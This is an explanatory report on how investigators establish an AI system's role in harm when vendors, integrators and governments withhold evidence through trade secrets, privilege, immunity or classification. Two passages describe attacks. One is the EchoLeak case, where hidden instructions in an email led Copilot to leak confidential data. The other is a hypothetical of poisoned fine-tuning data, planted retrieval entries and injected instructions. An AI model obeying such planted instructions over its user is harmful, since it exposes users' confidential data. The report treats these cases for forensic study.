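# Investigating harm involving AI when vendors, integrators and governments withhold evidence

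## What investigators must establish, and who holds the evidence

An investigation of harm involving artificial intelligence (AI) tries to establish whether and how an AI system contributed to an injury, a loss or a wrongful decision. Unlike product testing, it starts after the event, and its findings may have to withstand scrutiny in court or before a regulator. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, write that the investigator rarely has access to the whole system. One company built the model, another built it into a product, and a government or business used it. Any of them may have a legal ground to withhold its records.

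Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, counts more than 1,200 harms and near misses in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit catalogue that opened in 2020. But the catalogue depends on press coverage, and Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that such databases lack the activity logs and system details that would show what caused an incident.

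Four groups of official inquiries have left fuller records. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated fatal crashes of cars driving with some automation, including Teslas on Autopilot. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, examined a programme that raised unlawful welfare debts using a simple income-averaging formula and no machine learning. In the Netherlands, parliamentary and other inquiries traced how the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters, partly by using a risk-scoring model that learned from past cases. Reviews of military strikes, mostly by the armed forces that carried them out, have examined how sensors, staff and software (much of it conventional) contributed to the deaths of civilians or friendly troops.

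### Vendors, integrators and deployers

The vendor makes the model or software component. The integrator builds it into a larger product or service, and the deployer, such as a benefits agency or an army, uses the finished system. One company can fill two of these roles. In Hoffmann's example, if OpenAI builds a customer service chatbot on its own model for an insurance company, OpenAI is both vendor and integrator and the insurer is the deployer. The terms are also used inconsistently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) applies "deployer" to the firm that integrates the model, so an investigator has to check who did what before relying on a contract's labels.

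How much an investigator can learn depends on which party's records they can obtain. White-box access covers the model's internals, grey-box access covers its deployment logs and settings, and black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. The parties also tend to make different secrecy claims, meaning legal or contractual grounds for withholding evidence. Companies cite trade secrets, which are commercially valuable information that the holder takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. Governments can cite legal professional privilege for confidential communications with their lawyers, public interest immunity for documents whose release would do the public more harm than good, and classification, which limits a document to people with clearance.

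| Party | What it usually holds | Access those records give | Secrecy claim it tends to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Model weights, training data, version history, internal test results; request logs if it hosts the model | White-box | Trade secret |
| Integrator | Configuration, thresholds, prompts, connected databases, logs of inputs and outputs | Grey-box | Trade secret; confidentiality clauses in contracts |
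| Deployer | Case files, orders, staff instructions, records of human decisions; sometimes its own copy of the logs | Grey-box where it has logs, otherwise black-box | Privilege; public interest immunity; classification; privacy of the people in the files |
| Person harmed | Letters, payslips, the visible result | Black-box | Usually none |

In practice, the evidence is divided less neatly than in the table. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that an investigator may have a model's weights without its training data, or logs without the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's request).

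The explanations a party can test depend on the records it holds. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the data used to fine-tune the model, planted a false entry in the documents it consults, or slipped hostile instructions into its input. A model update or a weak check on transactions could also explain the behaviour. The firm can search its own logs for the false entry and the hostile instructions, but only the model's provider can examine the fine-tuning data. A regulator with neither set of records must probe the system from outside, and its conclusion will be less certain.

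Even if one company discloses everything, investigators may not find the cause, because the fault can lie in the combination of what several companies contributed. *Position is Power* (2025) describes how each organisation in a chain can add prompts to a language model while seeing only its own. If the model then treats one group of people worse, no organisation can tell whether the bias came from its own prompt, an earlier one, or the two together.

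Researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, through which a malicious email with hidden instructions could make the office assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. To narrow that down, they would need Microsoft's activity logs, its change records and the model's reasoning traces, though reasoning traces do not always reflect how a model reached its output.

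### Four questions about the system's causal role

"The AI caused it" bundles together several claims that need separate proof. The system's causal role is what it contributed to the harm, as distinct from the data, rules and people around it. An investigator can break it into four questions:

1. Was the system used in this case?
2. What did it output?
3. Did anyone act on the output?
4. Would the harm have happened without it?

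A missing output counts as an output here. If a system should have raised an alarm but didn't, the investigator asks who relied on the lack of an alarm.

In an invented case, a city stops a man's housing benefit in March, and his landlord evicts him in May. The city's benefits office uses a case-management service from an integrator. The service sends each claimant's details to a vendor's model, which scores the risk of undeclared income from 0 to 100. Every claim that scores above 80 joins a queue for suspension, and an officer approves the suspensions. The man had no undeclared income, and the wages on his file belonged to someone with the same name.

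The office does not know whether the model scored him, because its file reads "suspended after review" and officers also suspend claims on tip-offs. The integrator's job log would show whether his claim went through the service, but the integrator does not keep scores, so any score exists only on the vendor's servers. The office's screen records and the officer's memory could show whether the officer acted on the score. No single party can establish whether he would otherwise have kept the benefit, because that requires the vendor's March version of the model, the integrator's settings and the office's own rules, under which the mismatched wages might have stopped the payment anyway.

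Each party can now blame another. The office blames the service for putting the claim in the queue. The integrator says it passed on the vendor's score, using a threshold the office had chosen. The vendor says that its contract requires human review of every score and that the wage record was wrong before it arrived. All of these claims may be true. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI hiring, where every party can claim compliance while the combined system discriminates. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment and partly attributes it to poor record-keeping along the chain. Habit also contributes. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews in which engineers took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled.

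Sometimes the parties do not know the answer themselves. Arkansas used an algorithm based on classification rules, not machine learning, to turn a health questionnaire into hours of home care for disabled people. Many recipients lost hours although their health had not changed. As Hoffmann recounts, the software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and produced wrong results for more than 19% of beneficiaries. People complained for some time, but neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Even a sincere assurance that a system works is therefore weak evidence of what it did in a given case.

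### The but-for test and contributing factors

Lawyers call the question of whether the harm would have happened anyway the but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in the criminal law and the law of civil wrongs of English-speaking countries. For the evicted man, an investigator asks whether he would have kept his benefit without the score if everything else had stayed the same. A factor can pass the test without being the sole cause, so the wrong wage record and the officer's approval may pass too.

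The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. In the usual example, two hunters shoot a third man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Because he would have died even if one of them had not fired, neither counts as the cause under the test. Likewise, if a separate rule on mismatched wages stopped the same benefit payment on the same day as the model, neither the rule nor the model would count as the cause. Courts generally reject that result and hold both parties liable if both were at fault. If one sufficient cause took effect first and prevented the other from operating, they hold only the first party liable.

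*Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations*, a 2008 report by Michael Walker and Kym Bills for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes a revised test of causation proposed by legal theorists. Under this test, a factor counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the harm. The revised test is more complicated, does not solve every problem, and had not been widely adopted by 2008. An investigator can avoid much of the difficulty by reporting what the system did separately from what would probably have happened without it.

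Safety investigators more often refer to a contributing factor, which made the harm more likely or worse without being its only cause. Under the stricter test in ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*, a factor contributed if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened, its consequences would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. "Probably" means a likelihood of 66% or more.

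The clause about other contributing factors lets the investigator work backwards link by link, and the arithmetic of that matters. Suppose an update to the vendor's model probably produced the high score, the score probably produced the suspension, and the suspension probably produced the eviction, each with a likelihood of 70%. Every link passes. But if the links are independent and there was no other route, the likelihood that the update led all the way to the eviction is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. A civil court that asked whether the update more likely than not caused the eviction would say no. The ATSB accepts that the connection weakens with distance, because its aim is to find things worth fixing, and it warns readers not to take its contributing factors for causes in the legal sense. (The probability of necessity, the probability that a harm which followed a factor would not have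 happened without it, puts a number on the direct question.)

### Why "a human made the decision" does not settle the matter

When asked about a system, agencies and companies often say that a person made the final decision. That is frequently correct, since many of these products are decision-support systems, software that ranks, flags or recommends while a person formally decides. But it doesn't show what that person would have done without the software's output.

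Hoffmann describes a case involving the English tests that immigrants to the United Kingdom take. The testing company ETS used voice recognition software to catch people who sat the test for others, and two staff members had to agree before a flagged result became invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. The reviewers declared more than half of those invalid and the rest questionable, and the government used the list to cancel visas and begin deportations. Hoffmann suspects automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective than it is, and a tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

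Pressure can have the same effect as misplaced trust. NarxCare, a tool for American doctors and pharmacists, scores patients for their risk of opioid misuse. Its maker presents the score as information only. But many states require doctors to consult the tool, and in some the police can see its data without a warrant, so doctors who fear for their licences follow the score. In partly automated cars, drivers may have too little time to act. The US road safety regulator found many crashes in which the system had handed control to the driver less than a second before impact.

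Legal doctrine gives the human decision less weight than people who rely on it tend to assume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later person's act breaks the chain of causation only if that person acts voluntarily, free of threats or legal duty, independently of any motive the earlier party supplied, and with great culpability, usually intention or recklessness. An officer who approves a suspension in good faith because office procedure calls for it meets few of these conditions.

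It would be just as wrong to assume that the officer followed the flag, since the officer may have already decided because of a tip-off before opening the screen. Timestamps, the share of flags that staff overrule, and the same officers' handling of similar claims without a flag can help investigators tell.

### Kinds of investigation

The body that asks these questions affects the answers, since investigators differ in purpose, in powers and in how sure they must be.

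| Investigator | Purpose | Powers | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety board | Prevention | Often broad: can compel evidence and take custody of it | Varies; 66% likelihood at the ATSB |
| Public inquiry | Accountability, public confidence, recommendations | Usually can compel witnesses and documents | Often none fixed by law; usually starts from the civil standard |
| Regulator | Compliance with its rules | Information demands, inspections and penalties within its field | Set by statute, commonly the civil standard |
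| Court | Liability or guilt | Disclosure orders and sanctions; adverse inference, a conclusion against a party that fails to produce or keep evidence | Civil: more likely than not. Criminal: beyond reasonable doubt |
| Internal military review | Lessons, discipline, accountability to commanders | Orders to serving personnel; access to classified records; less hold over contractors | Varies; in the US Army, the greater weight of the evidence |
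| Outside investigator (journalist, researcher, campaign group) | Public accountability | None to compel; requests, interviews, tests from outside | Its own professional standard |

Safety boards avoid assigning blame so that people will speak to them candidly. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the international aviation standard, makes prevention the sole objective of an air accident investigation. Under NTSB (2022) regulations, investigations are likewise not conducted to determine rights, liabilities or blame, but investigators can enter property, seize records and issue subpoenas enforceable in federal court. The ATSB says it avoids assigning blame in order to obtain as much information as possible.

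Public inquiries come closer to assigning blame. Under the United Kingdom's *Inquiries Act 2005*, an inquiry panel cannot determine civil or criminal liability, but it can make findings of fact from which readers may infer liability. Regulators mostly assess whether a company met the applicable standards, which, as the ATSB observes, need not involve causation. A regulator's finding that a vendor broke record-keeping rules may therefore leave all four causal questions unanswered.

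Standards of proof are less exact than the table suggests. The ATSB cites American research in which people put the ordinary civil standard at or just above 50%, the intermediate standard of "clear and convincing" evidence at about 66%, and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 90% or more. Australian civil courts keep the threshold at "more likely than not" but expect stronger evidence for more serious findings, such as fraud.

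Two bodies can therefore agree about the same records and publish different findings. Suppose both think there is a 60% chance that the benefit would have continued without the score. A civil court could find that the score caused the suspension. Investigators using the ATSB scheme could not call the score a contributing factor. They would probably list it as an "other factor that increased risk", a category that also includes factors whose influence investigators could not determine from the available evidence.

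## Testing claims of secrecy and arranging restricted access

All of these investigators depend on records that other people hold and may refuse to release. In the housing benefit case, the vendor might call its March model a trade secret. The integrator might cite a confidentiality clause in its contract with the vendor, and the city might withhold its own review of the suspension as legal advice. Each ground for refusal has rules about who can claim it, what it covers and who settles a dispute. A refusal can fail under those rules before anyone has to weigh secrecy against the need for the evidence.

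An investigator can ask anyone who refuses to disclose evidence which passage is secret, what harm disclosure would do, and who would have to see the passage for that harm to happen. Someone who says only that the report is confidential hasn't answered any of these questions. Suppose the city's review is 40 pages long, and the vendor objects to its release because two pages describe its scoring method, which it fears competitors will see. That fear doesn't justify withholding the other 38 pages from the evicted man, or withholding the two pages from an investigator who is bound not to pass them on.

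The table gives the usual pattern, though details differ between countries.

| Ground | Who may assert it | Who decides a dispute | What it protects | What can override it | What to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | The company that lawfully controls the information | Court or regulator | Information that is valuable because competitors lack it | A legal duty to disclose, or a party's need for the evidence, usually with limits on who sees it | Which component would help a competitor? |
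| Contractual confidentiality | A party to the contract | Court, or an inquiry with power to compel | Whatever the clause covers | A legal order, or the other party's consent | Does the clause allow disclosure that the law requires? |
| Legal professional privilege | The client | Court, sometimes the inquiry | Confidential communications for legal advice or litigation | Waiver, use of the advice to further a crime or fraud, sometimes a statute | Would the document exist if nobody had needed a lawyer? |
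| Public interest immunity | Usually a government | Court or inquiry | Cabinet discussions, informers and similar interests | A stronger public interest in disclosure | Does the objection concern this document's contents or only its type? |
| Classification and state secrets | The government department that controls the information | The department grants clearance; a court rules on privilege | Military, intelligence and diplomatic information | Declassification, or access for cleared readers | Does the secret passage bear on the cause? |
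| An ally's control | The government that received the intelligence | A court or inquiry in the receiving country | The ally's willingness to keep sharing | The ally's consent, rarely a court order | Has anyone asked the ally? |

### Trade secrets and contracts

Under a 2016 EU directive, information is a trade secret only if its commercial value comes from its secrecy and people who normally deal with such information neither generally know it nor have ready access to it. Reasonable steps must also have been taken to keep it secret. A company that stamps "confidential" on a whole file has shown, at most, that it took those steps.

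In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union established that a company cannot be the judge of its own secrecy claim. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had carried out the assessment, to explain it. The firm argued trade secrecy in court and lost, but still gave her no more information. The information it had already given her implied that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

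A Vienna court then had to enforce the order and appointed an expert to work out what the firm had to disclose to her. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data were given the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. Those scores would have involved other people's data.

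The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK had a right to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied. A complex formula would not meet that standard, and EU data protection law does not necessarily require disclosure of the full algorithm. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the firm believed the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which would decide how much she could see. The judges also rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

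Such an explanation helps an investigator with one part of the but-for test. It shows whether different data would have produced a different score, but not what the mobile operator would have done with that score. The right belongs only to the person whose data a company processed, and it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so the city could point to the officer who approved the suspension. That defence may fail, because in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that a score can itself be the automated decision if the body that receives it draws strongly on it. The procedure is also unsettled, and Mondaq's commentary on the access ruling, *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, expects further questions about when and how companies should consult the authorities, as well as more work for the authorities.

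Confidentiality clauses bind only the parties who signed them. Many allow disclosure that the law requires, and a private contract does not ordinarily override a court order or an inquiry's power to compel evidence. An integrator willing to help may ask for a formal order, since complying with one protects it if the vendor later sues for breach. Investigators who cannot compel disclosure need the vendor's consent or another source for the same record.

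### Legal advice

Privilege belongs to the client, so the city, not its lawyer, decides whether to waive it. English and Australian courts weigh the confidentiality of a trade secret against the needs of the case, but they do not do this with privilege where it applies. The investigator therefore concentrates on whether it applies at all. Privilege covers communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts. A job log that the integrator's software created in March does not become privileged because someone emailed it to a lawyer in June.

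Reports that companies commission through their lawyers after a failure are a harder case, because such a report may be the only thorough account of what went wrong. After a 2019 data breach at the US bank Capital One, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over such a report because the bank would have commissioned much the same work for business reasons even if it had not expected a lawsuit. An investigator can ask who received the report, which budget paid for it, and whether engineers used it to repair the system.

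### Cabinet papers and a 2026 royal commission

Governments often claim public interest immunity for a whole class of documents, whatever each one contains. The Queensland Child Safety Inquiry's *Ruling on Claims of Public Interest Immunity* (2026) concerned forty papers that the state wanted to withhold on the grounds that they were cabinet documents and that ministers need confidentiality to speak candidly. The law firm Holding Redlich, commenting on an earlier Australian case, advises analysing every document separately, because different categories of cabinet paper receive different levels of protection.

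A federal inquiry in Australia rejected a claim of this type in 2026. The dispute concerned budgets, not AI, but it shows how a commissioner can use papers that a government wants to keep secret. The Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion was examining the attack at Bondi Beach on 14 December 2025, in which 15 people died. Commissioner Virginia Bell wanted to know how much of their funding the security agencies had devoted to counter-terrorism before the attack. The government claimed immunity on the advice of the prime minister's department. AAP's *Counter-terror records hidden from anti-Semitism probe* reports that ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, told the inquiry it had not itself tried to block access.

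According to *Labor urged secrecy over terror funding cut* (Karp, 2026), Steven Kennedy, the head of the prime minister's department, argued that a breach of confidentiality would undermine cabinet decision-making, and that the danger was greater because the subject was "both current and controversial". Government lawyers wanted Bell to find a strong and compelling reason before ordering disclosure. They accepted that she could inspect the documents to decide whether she needed them, but urged her not to take them into evidence. Kennedy also sought to protect discussions in a committee of department and agency heads that meets before the cabinet's own security committee.

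Bell ruled against the government on 8 April, 21 April and 9 June. Brown's *Royal commission rejects bid to keep documents secret* quotes her explanation that she could not judge whether the agencies had performed to "maximum effectiveness" without comparing their priorities and resources before and after August 2024. But she kept the documents from the public, and that restriction was part of her reasoning. According to AAP's *Anti-Semitism inquiry gets full counter-terrorism data*, she found in June that the public interest in a "limited scope of disclosure" outweighed the interest in strict confidentiality, so a request to publish everything would have been harder to justify.

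The public still learned something. Karp reports that Bell's interim report drew on classified material to conclude that counter-terrorism's share of intelligence funding had fallen significantly between 2020 and 2025, although total funding rose. Readers could not check the figures behind that sentence. (The Robodebt Royal Commission had its own dispute with the government over immunity.)

### *United States v. Reynolds* and military secrets

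The leading US case on military secrets, the Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), arose from an accident investigation. On 6 October 1948, a B-29 bomber's engine caught fire during a flight to test secret electronic equipment, and the aircraft crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Nine of the thirteen people aboard died, including three civilian observers. The observers' widows sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

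The Secretary of the Air Force refused to release the documents, saying the aircraft had been on a highly secret mission. The Air Force's senior lawyer swore that releasing them would seriously hamper national security, and offered to let the survivors testify about anything not classified. The trial judge asked to read the documents himself to check the claim. When the government refused that too, he treated its negligence as established and awarded damages, and an appeals court agreed with him.

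The US Supreme Court reversed the decision. It held that only the government can claim the privilege, and that the head of the department must do so formally after considering the matter in person. A judge then decides whether disclosure carries a reasonable danger of exposing military matters. The more a party needs the evidence, the further the judge should probe the claim, but no need overrides the privilege once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake. If the circumstances alone show the danger, the judge should not insist on reading the document, even in private.

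The justices thought the report might well mention the secret equipment. They saw nothing to suggest that the equipment had caused the crash, so they believed the widows could prove their case by questioning the survivors. But if the equipment had no bearing on the cause, the court could have ordered the Air Force to cut the passages about it and release the rest. No judge had read the report, so nobody outside the government knew whether that was possible. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher later argued that the court could have upheld the damages or had the report inspected privately, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *In the Name of National Security*.

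The widows settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of the original award. The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and in 2000 a daughter of one of the dead observers came across it through an internet search. The report recorded that the aircraft lacked heat shields that Air Force orders required to protect against engine fires, and that the crew had made mistakes in the emergency. It gave no technical account of the secret equipment. The survivors could have described the fire, but they may not have known which maintenance orders the Air Force had ignored.

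In *Herring v. United States* (2005), a federal appeals court refused to let the families reopen the case. To undo a final judgment for fraud on the court, they had to show that an officer of the court had deliberately deceived the judges. The appeals court found that the report's contents did not prove a lie, because the Air Force's sworn statements could be read as referring to the mission and the workings of the B-29 as well as to the new equipment, and read that way they were true. An investigator who suspects that a secrecy claim is too broad should therefore press for someone independent to read the document when the claim is made, because its later release may not change the outcome.

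*Reynolds* was a civil claim against the government. The court noted that a government prosecuting someone cannot use its privileges to deprive the accused of material evidence, so a criminal defendant has leverage that a bereaved family suing the government does not. A classification stamp alone carries less weight than a formal claim of privilege. An official may stamp a whole document because of one paragraph, and the stamp does not settle whether a court or a cleared inquiry may read the rest. The 2009 US executive order on classification forbade officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or error, or to prevent embarrassment.

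A government usually receives an ally's intelligence on the understanding that it will not disclose it without the ally's consent. The best-known test of this came in Britain, where Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee, sought publication of seven paragraphs in which English judges had summarised American intelligence about his treatment. The Foreign Secretary objected that the United States might share less intelligence in future. In 2010 the Court of Appeal gave the objection great weight but ordered publication, partly because an American court had already described the same treatment in a public judgment. Parliament responded in 2013 by barring courts from ordering disclosure of sensitive intelligence in that type of claim. Investigators may therefore have more success looking for the same fact in the ally's own public records than arguing for release of the secret copy.

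### The case for secrecy

Some of what companies and governments withhold would do real damage if it became public. Someone who learns how a fraud score works can arrange a claim to avoid a high score, and an enemy who learns how a targeting system works can evade it. The *Reynolds* court ruled during rearmament, when new electronic devices had become central to air power, and it had reason to take the danger of disclosure seriously even if the accident report turned out to be mundane.

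The commercial argument is also serious. Mark Perlin, a founder of the DNA-analysis company Cybergenetics, told a New Jersey court that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that his source code would be valuable to them. A company that expects every lawsuit to expose its methods has less reason to spend money developing them. Officials who expect their candid advice to appear in a newspaper may stop writing it down, which would leave future inquiries with fewer records to obtain.

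These arguments justify withholding material from fraudsters and enemies, competitors, or the press more easily than from an investigator. But investigators do leak and can lose laptops, and a company may reasonably doubt that a small inquiry can guard a model as well as the company does. An investigator who wants access has to offer terms that address that doubt.

### Reading material without publishing it

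*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), decided by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, contains the fullest argument over such terms. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City, prosecutors used Cybergenetics' TrueAllele program to link Pickett to DNA on a revolver and a ski mask. TrueAllele runs a statistical model, and the court's description of it mentions no machine learning. The program compares the probability that a given person contributed to a mixed sample with the probability that an unrelated person did. The defence asked for the source code during a hearing on whether the method was reliable enough to use as evidence, after Perlin had testified for the state and before the defence cross-examined him.

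Cybergenetics offered to let one defence expert read the code on an isolated computer, at a time and place of the company's choosing, under supervision and video surveillance. The expert could take only handwritten notes, had to surrender them afterwards (a demand the company later dropped), and would automatically owe $1,000,000 for any breach. Perlin estimated that reading the roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, objected that the terms would stop him from compiling or running the program, documenting his findings properly, or emailing specialists in biology or statistics. He doubted that any expert would accept the liability.

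The defence proposed that its expert still use an isolated computer, but with the necessary software and with permission to copy relevant lines into a report. The lawyers would file everything under seal, people with an interest in competing products could not take part, and a breach could bring civil and criminal penalties.

In Pickett's case, the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division ordered access to TrueAllele's code and development records, including tests, bug reports and change logs, under a protective order, which limits who may see material and what they may do with it. A defendant must first show a particular need for access, and the judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, what safeguards are available and any other relevant facts. The state had pointed to more than thirty validation studies and publications, and to other courts that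 had accepted TrueAllele without a code review. Upturn, an advocacy group, replied that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than any of the studies.

The findings of earlier reviews of forensic software also influenced the judges. When a federal judge unsealed the code of FST, a DNA program that New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions, Adams found coding errors and found that the code did not implement the methods behind FST's validation studies. The judges also cited coding errors in a competing program, STRmix, but its maker objected in STRmix (2021) that the case contained incorrect comments about its software, so FST is the safer example. Because the ruling protects a criminal defendant challenging novel evidence, a journalist or a bereaved family could use the court's reasoning but could not rely on its order.

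Protective orders and supervised inspections are two of several arrangements, and all of them cost something.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective order | Named people receive the material and face penalties for misusing it | Negotiation, sealed filings | Other victims of the same system cannot use what the readers learn |
| Supervised inspection | An expert reads the material on the holder's equipment | Expert hours, legal risk | The expert may see the code but not run it or see the data |
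| Neutral expert | A court or inquiry appoints someone to read the material and report | Fees, and a search for someone without ties to the parties | The question is too narrow, and the parties cannot check the answer |
| Cleared panel | Investigators with clearance read everything and publish their conclusions | Vetting, secure premises | The panel lacks technical skill, or readers must take its word |
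| Special advocate | A cleared lawyer argues for someone excluded from secret hearings | Separate hearings, few qualified lawyers | The advocate cannot discuss the secret evidence with that person |
| Unclassified substitute | The holder supplies a summary, an edited copy or a witness | Disputes over wording | The holder leaves out the passage that explains the cause |
| Regulator's access | Officials use statutory powers and keep the material confidential | Staff and technical capacity | The people harmed never see the evidence |

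Access to code without data is especially likely to mislead an expert when the system uses machine learning. The code of an older program such as TrueAllele contains most of the method, but a learned model's code may be short and ordinary, and its behaviour comes from weights derived from the training data. An expert who read the housing vendor's code could correctly report that it had no errors, because the man's high score would have come from another person's wages, which appear only in the input record. To test what happened to him, the expert needs the March version of the model with its weights, the integrator's settings, the input record, and permission to change the wages and run the model again.

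Britain has used special advocates since the late 1990s, mainly in immigration and terrorism cases. The advocate can challenge the secret evidence and press for more disclosure, but after reading the evidence generally needs permission to communicate with the person concerned. If a secret log places someone at an address on a certain night, the advocate cannot simply ask them where they were. Since a 2009 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, British courts have required in some of these cases that the person be told enough about the allegations to instruct the advocate effectively. An inquiry into a military strike could appoint an advocate for the victims' families in the same way, provided the families received the gist of the military's account.

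When a party offers a substitute for withheld evidence, someone else needs to compare it with the original. In American criminal cases, a judge may let prosecutors replace a classified document with a summary or an admission of facts if the defendant keeps substantially the same ability to mount a defence. In *Reynolds*, the government offered the survivors' testimony in place of the report, but nobody independent compared the two.

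### Regulators' access under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, regulators can obtain evidence without negotiating access. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text as amended this year. Article 74 entitles national market surveillance authorities to full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, where their tasks require it. The provider, usually the vendor or the integrator, must grant this access. An authority can obtain source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess whether the system meets the act's technical requirements, and has exhausted checks based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient. Neither rule mentions a model's weights.

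Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026 and the confidentiality rules in Article 78 since 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the amending law (Council of the European Union, 2026) postpones the technical requirements until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as welfare and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An authority that asked for source code today would struggle to show that it needed the code to assess requirements that are not yet in force. Older systems have a later deadline; for example, if the city's scoring service were in the EU and already in use before December 2027, its provider and the city would have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changed its design first. When the European Commission proposed the amendments, it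 acknowledged that member states had been slow to designate the authorities that would use these powers. The act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the general-purpose model inside it, the act lets the authority ask the AI Office, the Commission's regulator, to enforce access. The AI Office then has 30 days to pass on any information it considers relevant. When one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office generally supervises the system, and can order the company to explain how the system works and to keep the data and documents the office needs.

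Article 78 requires regulators to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only data that is strictly necessary. When a police, immigration or asylum authority is the provider of a high-risk system, the technical documentation stays on its premises, and only regulators' staff with the right clearance may read it or a copy. Regulators must also delete the data they collect as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose, so a court or inquiry that asks for it two years later may find that the regulator has deleted its copy.

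## Preserving the evidence and reconstructing what the system did

Winning access to a record does not help if someone has already deleted it. If the vendor in the housing benefit case deletes requests to its model after 30 days, the man's March score is gone by the end of April, before anyone thinks to investigate. That period is realistic, since Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers contracts under which they stored nothing by default.

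Companies often learn of a failure only when someone complains. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. A person who complains to a benefits office may not know that it uses AI, so weeks can pass before anyone asks the vendor to keep the evidence.

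### What to secure first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect first whatever will disappear first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt that rule to AI systems and rank nine kinds of evidence, starting with the most fleeting:

1. The working memory of the AI chips, which the next request may overwrite.
2. The context window, meaning everything the model received for one request, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents. It usually vanishes with the request unless the service logs it.
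3. Network traffic and calls to other software while they are in transit.
4. The memory of the computer that runs the service, which a restart erases.
5. Logs of requests, responses and routing, which usually have a deletion date.
6. The retrieval store, meaning the documents or database entries the model consults, which staff edit and re-index.
7. Saved records of an AI agent's actions, and any memory it carries between sessions.
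8. The model's weights, which last until the vendor retires that version.
9. The training data and the records of how the vendor made the model.

Most investigators arrive too late to collect the first four kinds of evidence in the ranking unless the service or another recording tool has saved a copy, so their first realistic target is the logs. The ranking reflects how quickly evidence disappears, not how useful it is. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the evidence best able to explain a failure, such as the weights and training data, often lasts longest but stays with the vendor. They have not tested their procedure on a set of real investigations.

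On the first day, an investigator therefore has to copy the evidence within reach and write to whoever holds the rest. In the housing case, the city can copy its case file and screen records, and the integrator can export its job log and save its settings. The investigator should ask the vendor by letter to keep the March version of the model and any surviving requests about this claim. The letter should give the claim number, the dates and the time zone, and ask the vendor to suspend automatic deletion. A request to "preserve all relevant data" leaves the vendor to decide what is relevant. An investigator without legal powers cannot force the vendor to comply, but the letter proves that the vendor knew about the request, which matters if a court later considers an adverse inference.

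Evidence about people's decisions disappears too, though more slowly. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of design changes made after launch, known risks, and who approved what. In the housing case, those records might show why the office chose 80 as its threshold and whether anyone had warned that it was too low.

### Hashes, custody and version records

A hash is a string of characters that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing a single letter in the file produces a different string. An investigator who records the hash when copying a log can show a year later that nobody has altered the copy. The chain of custody is the written record of who has held an item, when they held it and what they did to it. Examiners normally work on a copy and leave the original alone.

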